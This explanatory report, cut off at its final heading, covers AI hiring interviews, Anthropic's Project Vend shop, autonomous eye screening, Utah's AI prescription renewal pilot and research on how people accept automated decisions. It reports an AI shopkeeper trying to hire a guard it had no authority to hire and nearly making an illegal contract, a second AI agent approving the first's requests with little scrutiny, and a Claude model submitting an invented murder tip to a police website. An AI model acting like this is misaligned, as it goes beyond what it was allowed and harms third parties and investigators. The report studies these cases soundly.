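| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
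|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

In a survey after the trial, only 15% of the recruiters correctly predicted that applicants interviewed by the AI would receive more offers, and 61% thought its interviews would be worse.

Retention increased because the AI's interviews led to more hires. People who started the job were no more likely to stay, with 82% still there a month later in both groups. This is still a good result for the company, since the extra hires could easily have been worse. The 2026 version adds that the productivity of hired workers did not decline.

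### Why offers rose

Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI collected better information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Applicants also spoke to the AI in ways that recruiters tended to reward, such as with more back-and-forth exchanges. In the 2026 version, they emphasise consistency. Recruiters conduct the same interview in different ways, which makes applicants harder to compare.

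Another possible reason is that the AI screened out fewer applicants during interviews. In the transcripts, about a quarter of human interviews ended early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the job, compared with about 7% of AI interviews. Some applicants whom a human interviewer would have stopped may therefore have gone on to take the test and receive an offer. If so, replacing the interviewer also removed some early human decisions, even though a recruiter still made the final one. This comparison is less reliable than the main results because it used only 1,891 transcripts of human interviews.

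Recruiters may also have scored the AI's interviews more generously than their own. They knew who had conducted each interview, and gave applicants interviewed by the AI an average interview score of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for the others. The AI's applicants did no better on the standardised test, and slightly worse on the language part. Their higher interview scores could reflect better interviews or more lenient scoring.

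When the AI conducted the interview instead of a recruiter, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test. This seems sensible, because the test result did not depend on the interviewer.

Recruiters could make more offers only because these jobs had no fixed number of places. Turnover in call centres is very high, and recruiters offered work to anyone who was good enough. An employer with 100 applicants for one role can't make 12% more offers. It might still choose a better person after more consistent interviews, but the trial didn't test that. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, quotes his similar caution that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

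The researchers registered the trial in advance. The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the company after the study ended.

### Choice, failures and delay

Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer and did, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among online applicants and 69% among those who came to a recruitment site.

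This is stronger evidence than opinions about an imagined interview, because the applicants wanted real jobs. But they were choosing only who would interview them, not who would make the hiring decision. Convenience probably mattered, since the AI could interview them at any time, including straight after the invitation. When someone did not respond to the invitation, the AI called, explained how it worked and then asked them to choose, which may have led more applicants to pick the AI.

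Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an employer that offers the choice could come to treat it as a sign of an applicant's quality, which would be unfair to a good applicant who chose the AI just to get an earlier appointment.

Applicants assigned to an AI interviewer were about as likely to recommend the company to a friend as those assigned to a human. They found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by humans). Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, and the rest may have had different views.

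The AI had technical failures in 7% of its interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. The trial counted these applicants in the AI group's results, so the 12% increase in offers already allows for the failures, though that does little for an applicant whose interview crashed.

With the AI, applicants were interviewed sooner, but hiring took longer overall. Among online applicants who eventually started work, the median wait for an interview fell from about 12 hours to 8, but the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7. Recruiters already know what was said in interviews they have just conducted, but they have to review the recording or transcript of an AI interview. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it.

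These figures measure waiting time, not hours of work, so they can't show how much longer each review took. The queue did move from the interview to the decision. The company could shorten it by hiring more reviewers, which would use up some of the savings, or by letting recruiters skim, which would bring the process closer to nominal review.

The savings were not large. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview cost about $2.48 in a low-wage country, and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. If the AI cost $10,000 to set up, a company paying $1.30 per interview would break even after about 8,500 interviews, and one paying $3.03 never would. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs an estimated $6.37, even a company paying $3.03 would break even after about 3,000 interviews. The calculation leaves out any extra time recruiters spend reviewing.

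### An AI shopkeeper

In both trials, the companies kept a person who could change the outcome. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, went further in 2025 with a small shop in its San Francisco office. It ran the shop with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety.

Claude chose what to stock and when to reorder, set prices, and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. It didn't need anyone's approval for a price or a discount. People did the physical work, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler.

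The shop lost money. Claude priced metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It gave discounts to customers who asked, and gave some items away. It also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist.

The losses showed up in the accounts, and customers pointed out some mistakes as they happened, but this did not always help. One employee asked why the shop offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claude announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

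Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second trial, in which the company used newer versions of Claude and gave the agent better tools, including one that always showed what each item had cost. It also instructed the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. The agent still could not pay suppliers by itself, so a person remained involved in every purchase.

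Anthropic also added a second AI agent as the shop's "CEO", with authority over financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But when the first agent asked to treat a customer leniently, the second approved the request about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the second agent, and notes that the two agents shared many weaknesses because they used the same model. Approval by a second agent was therefore a poor substitute for approval by a person.

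The agents also nearly made an illegal contract when an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions. Neither agent saw a problem, but another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the "CEO" cancelled the plan. Separately, the shopkeeper tried to hire someone as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, until an employee told it that it had no authority to hire people.

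Colleagues, rather than any formal check, caught both mistakes. They happened to see the conversations, and one of them knew an obscure law. The shop's results may overstate or understate the problems an ordinary business would have. Its customers enjoyed testing the agent, so it probably faced more unreasonable requests than most shops do. But they also understood AI unusually well and had no reason to hide its errors, while an ordinary customer might keep quiet about a contract that was illegal but profitable.

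### A false tip to the police

The agent's mistakes in the shop mostly affected people who knew about the experiment, but in July 2026 another of Anthropic's models took an action that affected people who did not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists it among several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites.

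Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model submitted a form in which it falsely claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched a description.

Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, according to a passage from its report included in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. A person given the same instructions would almost certainly have known not to invent evidence in a murder case, so perhaps nobody thought to prohibit it.

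The police website flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Police said they had found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police department calling the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

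Anthropic says that this and the other cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. In this case, that was because the recipient's spam filter stopped the tip, not because of Anthropic's own safeguards. Officials did not explain why the filter flagged it. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent time on a false lead for more than two months before anyone could tell them that a machine had written it.

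No one knew enough to complain, which helps explain the delay. The police did not know that the tip was false, and Anthropic did not know that its model had sent it. By contrast, a shop's customers notice when they pay too much, and a rejected applicant at least knows about the rejection. Only a check of the model's actions could have revealed the false tip quickly.

Anthropic told the police that it had shut down the automated testing process and added a validation step for future tests. This kind of testing would be very slow if a person had to approve every action, but most of the model's actions only involved reading pages. Requiring approval only before the model sent something to an outside organisation would have stopped the tip and left the rest of the work automated.

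## Medical decisions made without a clinician

Automation is easier to test in parts of medicine than in a shop or a call centre. The task can be narrow, such as deciding whether a photograph shows one disease, and researchers can often check the software's answer by examining the same patient more thoroughly. Companies also usually have to show a regulator trial results before selling a new kind of diagnostic device.

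Eye screening for people with diabetes went through such a trial before clinics used it. Utah's AI prescription renewals began without one, under a state agreement that suspends some of the usual rules. Doctors are checking the AI's recommendations during the pilot.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can usually prevent blindness, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye checks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for this disease without a clinician interpreting the photographs of the retina. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist for examination and treatment or advises another screening in a year.

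*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the original trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, including scans the software did not receive. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had disease that called for a referral. The software detected 173 of them and missed 25.

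The software referred 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of people without it (its specificity). Both figures are corrected for how the trial recruited patients, and both exceeded minimums set in advance. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, a clinic with these rates would find 87 of them, miss 13 and refer 84 healthy people unnecessarily. The 13 would normally have another chance to be diagnosed at the next screening, so a miss is less serious here than in an emergency.

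These rates leave out people whose photographs the software cannot grade. Staff can retake the picture or use drops to widen the pupil, and if that fails they should refer the patient to a specialist. In the trial, the software could grade about 96% of patients. Good photographs can be harder to take in ordinary clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a different system, made by Google, in clinics in Thailand. That system rejected 21% of 1,838 images, often because of poor lighting.

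Declining to grade an unclear photograph is the safe choice only if the patient then sees a specialist. If 20 of 100 people with retinopathy have ungradable photographs and half of those 20 never see a specialist, the screening programme would find about 80 of the 100 rather than 87.

The benefit of the software may come more from convenience than from accuracy. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group had an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the others. For most of these patients, the realistic alternative to the software was no exam. The AI found a possible problem in 25 people, but only 16 of them went on to see a specialist,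 and the other nine did not get the care they needed.

The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for wrong results from its software and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, recommends this arrangement for autonomous systems because the doctor who orders the test cannot check the result.

### Utah's plan to remove doctors in stages

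Doctronic, a New York start-up, has built an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

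Utah law normally reserves renewals for licensed prescribers, but a state office can suspend such rules so that companies can test AI. The terms for Doctronic appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Doctors' involvement falls in three phases:

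| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, a person reviews the AI's decisions before they take effect. In phase two, the decisions take effect first, so a patient may already be taking the medicine when a doctor finds a problem. In phase three, a doctor would never look at 90–95% of the renewals. Pharmacists would see a label showing that the renewal came from an AI system, and they or the patient could ask for a doctor's review.

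Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals with Doctronic began in December 2025, a month before the state announced it, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Many early reports suggested that doctors had no part in it. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) wrote that the AI needed no doctor, and in July Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) still described renewals "without a doctor". Renewals without a doctor were planned only for later phases. The agreement, made before the pilot began, required doctors to approve phase-one renewals, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirmed in April that they were reviewing every one. The state had encouraged the misunderstanding by advertising "autonomous AI" in its launch announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic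 Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

Reports also differ about what the number 250 counts. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, whatever they take. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so Becker's version would have required at least 2,250 checked prescriptions. Under the actual rule, 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, little more than one patient per drug. Some patients renew several medicines, but the state still can't learn much from phase one about the safety of most individual drugs.

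### Which drugs the AI can renew

The list includes contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). Axios reported that the list also excluded painkillers, but it contains ibuprofen and naproxen.

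The pilot's exclusion of drugs that need monitoring is incomplete. In the same memorandum, the state office proposed requiring current laboratory results before renewals for patients on three drugs that reduce clotting, including apixaban. It also proposed requiring a blood test for people taking the diuretic chlorthalidone and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. These proposals came about five months after the launch and followed public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, lists the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

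### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

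| AI's answer | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought it too cautious | 9 |

The six renewals that doctors questioned matter most for safety, because in phase two they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. The nine unnecessary escalations mainly wasted time. State officials said they welcomed this caution in a new system and were in no hurry to reduce it.

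The company may be keener. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That change would probably turn some of the nine into renewals, but it might also add to the six. The agreement rates from phase one would then describe an older version of the system. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, warning that companies may change an AI tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

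When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. This figure makes the AI look better than it should, because each recommendation had two chances to be approved. No second doctor reviewed the 91% that the first doctor had accepted, and one might have questioned some of them.

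According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that many of the disputes were differences of opinion. But the rise from 91% to 97% implies that the second doctor still had doubts in about a third of the disputed cases, while the first doctors had doubts about only 9% of all recommendations. The disputed cases therefore seem to have been harder than average, unless the second doctors were influenced by knowing that a colleague had objected.

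Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended about 180 renewals. Even if all 180 had gone ahead without a doctor and none had caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 60. This is the usual 95% upper limit, which is 3 divided by the number of cases. With 1,250 renewals and no serious harm, the limit would fall to about one in 400.

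### Why agreement with a doctor is not enough

The Utah doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI did not ask the right question, the AI and the doctor could agree on a dangerous renewal. In the eye trial, by contrast, the graders had better images than the software, so they could find disease that the software's images did not show.

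According to the state's memorandum, Surescripts records which medicines a patient has received but does not reliably record her blood pressure, her laboratory results or whether she is pregnant. A hospital may have told her to stop taking a drug that still looks active in the records. This is a broken-leg case that a doctor looking at the same file would also miss. The state concedes that incomplete information does the most harm in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

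Utah considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record or a free video appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of the two, and that the company record why any patients refuse. The state argued that a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up about 22% of adults in Utah. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little attention. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. Utah also already lets pharmacists issue some emergency refills using only the pharmacy's own records.

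That is a reasonable reply to anyone comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. It also weakens the pilot's main measure of safety, which is the AI's agreement with doctors. If doctors often approve renewals without much thought, their agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is safe. The reviewers in this pilot were also Doctronic's own doctors. Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

Agreement also depends on what researchers count. Doctronic's application cited a company study of 500 urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. So in at least 18% of cases, the study counted the treatment plans as matching even though the AI and the clinician disagreed about the most likely illness. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from renewing a medicine that someone already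 takes.

Patient outcomes would be more informative than agreement rates. Utah could, for example, randomly offer some patients AI renewals and leave others to renew as usual, then compare hospital admissions, side effects and gaps in treatment. This could reveal benefits as well as harms. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A patient who would run out of medicine while waiting three weeks for a perfect renewal may be better off with a slightly imperfect one today. Agreement rates don't measure how many of Doctronic's users would otherwise have run out.

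After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The office had scheduled most outcome measures for the later phases. Because a doctor could stop any dangerous renewal in phase one, the safety record reflects the AI and the doctors together, and is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be without them.

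### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. Without it, they warned, patients could spend months or years on outdated treatment.

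State officials refused the next day. They said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was checking every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They offered to share the data with the board. Fierce Healthcare reports that the two sides later set up a joint working group.

The reply addressed the worry about patients in phase one but did much less to address the worry about phase three, when doctors would check only a sample. The American College of Physicians focused on phase three, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

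Utah's officials found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Yet the company's agreement with the state preserved patients' right to sue, and Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a doctor's standard. In the May memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals in the pilot. Its slides for the board list clearer liability terms among the improvements.

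Sara Gerke, who has studied the pilot, told the University of Illinois that it might be violating federal law. However, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

A doctor still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, about ten months after the launch, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) from the Hungarian news site Origo. Utah requires consistent safety in phase one before phase two can start, so reaching 250 patients is not enough to end the doctors' review. The original agreement ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

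Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more medical pilots that Utah announced that month. August AI's pilot also renews existing prescriptions. It starts with about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can write a first prescription. It scores the severity of a patient's acne from facial photographs and chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments.

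Nolla's pilot removes doctors in similar stages but has stricter conditions. At first, two doctors review every prescription. To move to the next phase, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and must never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug or who needs a doctor immediately. Doctronic's agreement lists how often its AI matches doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

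Whether a system met the 95% rule would depend heavily on how Utah counted disagreements. Doctronic's system would fail on the first doctor's opinion (91%) but pass if approval from either of two doctors were enough (97%). The rule on hard stops is harder to meet by changing a definition, and it covers the mistakes most likely to injure someone. But 250 patients may include very few people with a rare reason to avoid a drug, so an AI system could meet this rule because it had hardly been tested on such cases.

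## Whether people accept automated decisions

Utah's pilot measured whether doctors agreed with an AI system, but the people who receive an automated decision may judge it differently. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run hundreds of experiments comparing how people respond to AI and to a person. Some found that people avoid algorithms, and others that people prefer them. Two meta-analyses from 2025 partly explain why the results differ.

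### How strong the preference for people is

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, argue that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. The researchers pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), and a group of coders rated each kind on both conditions.

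People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred a person otherwise (d = −0.50). Cohen's d is almost the same measure as the Hedges' g used for the laboratory experiments. A negative d here means people responded less favourably to AI than to a person.

People favor AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't require treating them as individuals, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer fails the second, because patients want a doctor to treat them as individuals even if the AI is just as good. Hiring is harder to classify, because a recruiter may see sorting CVs as an impersonal chore that software does better, while applicants see their applications as very personal. The software's buyer and the applicants it assesses can therefore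 disagree about using it even if they agree on its accuracy.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). On a 1-to-7 rating scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, this is a difference of about 0.3 points. It also means that a randomly chosen participant who rated a person would give a higher rating than one who rated an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. With an effect of −0.50, this would happen about 64% of the time.

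The average is a poor predictor of any particular case. The 95% prediction interval in *Descriptive Statistics*, the full results that Zehnle's team put online, runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new experiment could find a very strong preference for people or a strong preference for AI.

| Results included | Number of results | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |
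| Entertainment and lifestyle | 81 | −0.18 |
| Healthcare | 55 | −0.19 |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 |
| Law and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |
| Transport | 7 | −0.80 |
| AI with limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| Compared with a non-expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| Compared with an expert | 355 | −0.27 |

The two rows on autonomy matter most here. People were clearly averse to AI that acted largely by itself, but showed almost no aversion to AI with limited autonomy. They were also more averse to AI in welfare and law, where people often can't take their case elsewhere, than in most other fields. However, the averages for welfare and law come from few results.

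Some of the variation comes from how researchers ask the question. The average effect was −0.38 when the same participants judged both a person and an AI, and −0.19 when each participant judged only one. A direct comparison seems to bring out a preference that people might not otherwise express, but someone who receives a refusal by email usually has nothing to compare it with.

Aversion has also declined, from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), pooled 287 results covering more than 119,000 people and also found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI. But the newest studies in Zehnle's analysis date from 2023, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to today's AI agents.

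The two main meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found by far the strongest aversion when researchers described the AI as a robot (−0.83, based on 13 of the 440 effect sizes), while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than algorithms. Findings about such small subgroups are probably not reliable enough to guide an organisation's choices.

### Attitudes and behaviour

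People's feelings about AI are more negative than their opinion of its abilities. In the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, where negative values favour humans over AI, the average effect was −0.31 for feelings, −0.22 for behaviour and −0.11 for judgments such as how competent the AI was. In studies since 2020, people no longer judged humans to be more competent than AI (0.02), but they still felt more negatively about AI (−0.17).

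Much of the research on "behaviour" covers what people say they would do. Only 67 of the 440 results measured actual behaviour, and only 21 came from field settings. The average effect was smaller for actual behaviour than for other measures (−0.14 compared with −0.23), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Qin and colleagues found the opposite, with more appreciation of AI in attitudes than in behaviour. So it is unclear whether people who say they dislike AI would avoid it in practice.

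Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but their separate comparisons only weakly support this. Aversion was slightly greater in field studies than elsewhere (−0.25 compared with −0.21), and offering participants real incentives made no significant difference.

### Acceptance, fairness, trust and compliance

Researchers use several measures that are easy to confuse:

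- Acceptance is a willingness to have AI do something that a person could do. Li and colleagues include both favourable attitudes towards the AI and the choice to use it.
- Perceived fairness is a judgment about the result, the procedure or the information that people received. A rejected applicant may think the procedure was fair and the result wrong.
- Trust is a willingness to rely on the decision-maker. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, distinguish it from trustworthiness, which depends on whether the decision-maker seems able, well-meaning and honest.
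- Compliance means only that people go along with the decision, perhaps because they have no choice.

Many of the pooled studies concern consumers, who can refuse an automated service. An investor who dislikes automated advice, for example, can pay a human adviser. Yurrita and colleagues point out that people who deal with a public authority have no other provider. If they keep using an automated service, that shows they need it but gives little evidence of what they think of it.

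A lack of complaints also doesn't necessarily mean that people accept automated decisions. A job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't object to its use, so her silence shows at most that she complied with the decision.

### Outcomes and stakes

People tend to think a decision is fairer when it goes their way. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers told online participants that an algorithm had decided whether they passed a "Master" qualification test, when the result was random. Some participants saw figures showing that the algorithm made similar numbers of mistakes for different demographic groups, while others saw figures showing that it was biased.

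Participants who passed rated the algorithm as fairer than those who failed did. Passing or failing affected ratings more than learning that the algorithm was biased against particular groups. The researchers assigned the results at random, so the difference in ratings can't be due to better candidates understanding the test better.

An employer that asks its new recruits about its screening software will therefore get flattering answers. It also can't win over the other applicants by giving them favourable outcomes, since it has to reject most people who apply.

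The effect of the stakes is less clear. *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Esade, the business school of one of Zehnle's co-authors, reports that people respond most negatively in high-stakes fields such as transport, law and welfare. But when Zehnle's team classified tasks by how serious their consequences were, the average was −0.28 for high-stakes tasks and −0.17 for low-stakes ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The averages for healthcare and entertainment were also almost the same.

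*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) describes an experiment by Araujo and colleagues in which people rated algorithms and humans as similarly fair overall. They rated algorithms as fairer when the consequences were severe, as in deciding whether to bring criminal charges rather than whether to issue a parking fine. Perhaps serious decisions make people worry more about both human prejudice and machines, in which case higher stakes could push opinion either way.

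### A person in the process

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested how fair people think public decisions are under several degrees of human involvement. They asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate the fairness of three kinds of decision: where police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures, applied to all three decisions.

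| Procedure | Fairness (1 to 7) | Perceived accuracy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| An official always analyses the case as well as seeing the algorithm's assessment | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| An official decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official decides, but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People rated full automation the least fair procedure, but its average rating was still on the fair side of the scale's midpoint. The gap between the best and worst procedures was 0.56 points, about a third of a standard deviation.

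In the third row, the official kept the final say but analysed only some of the cases. Participants rated this about as fair as a decision made entirely by a person, and the small difference could be due to chance. This is the most awkward result in the table for anyone who sees human involvement as a safeguard, because review that was close to nominal was enough to remove most of the objection to automation. Under the ICO's test, the cases that the official did not analyse would probably count as solely automated.

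Beliefs about accuracy explained much of the preference for a person and an algorithm working closely together, but the dislike of full automation stayed about the same after the researchers allowed for perceived accuracy. Participants seem to have objected to the absence of a person in itself. However, they were online workers judging imagined policies, and they might have felt differently about a search of their own street.

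Other experiments have had mixed results. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent their homes to holidaymakers, then showed 223 participants scenarios in which a city used either AI alone or AI and a civil servant to look for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought the combination was more capable and better-intentioned than AI alone, and those who saw the decision-maker as capable and honest also tended to see the process as fairer. Whether the AI followed rules or calculated probabilities made no clear difference, nor did whether its data were public.

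But two earlier experiments, one of them by Yurrita's group, found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a process with a human supervisor. In the group's experiment, the supervisor looked only at cases where the AI had low confidence. People may value a person who takes part in their decision more than one who supervises the system, although the results in the table above only partly fit this explanation.

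Human review can also make a process seem fairer than it is, because reviewers may adopt the system's bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a moderately biased AI, they followed its preference, whichever group it favoured. When the AI was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

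### Explanations and the right to contest

Explanations for a refused loan vary in how much information they give the borrower. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) describes an experiment on refused loans with three levels of explanation. The first lists the facts used in the decision, such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan. The second adds how much each fact counted. The third adds three changes, any one of which would have led to approval. The third is the most useful to someone who wants to apply again, because it might show that a smaller loan would have been approved.

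Yurrita and colleagues report that explanations have made people feel better informed in several experiments. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who felt better informed also tended to rate the whole process as fairer. But explanations do not seem to close the gap between AI and people. In the results from Zehnle's team, the average effect was −0.22 with an explanation and −0.21 without. Only 13 of the 440 results involved an explanation, so this comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

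*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports an experiment in which a right to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. A possible reason is that the person affected holds the right to object but doesn't see the oversight. Control also mattered in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, in which people chose an algorithm more often if they could adjust its answer.

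An explanation may reveal that the lender used the wrong income, and an appeal may correct the error. Perceived fairness doesn't measure this practical value, because people can feel well informed by a clear explanation of a mistaken decision and reassured by an appeal process they never use.

### Comparison with human failings

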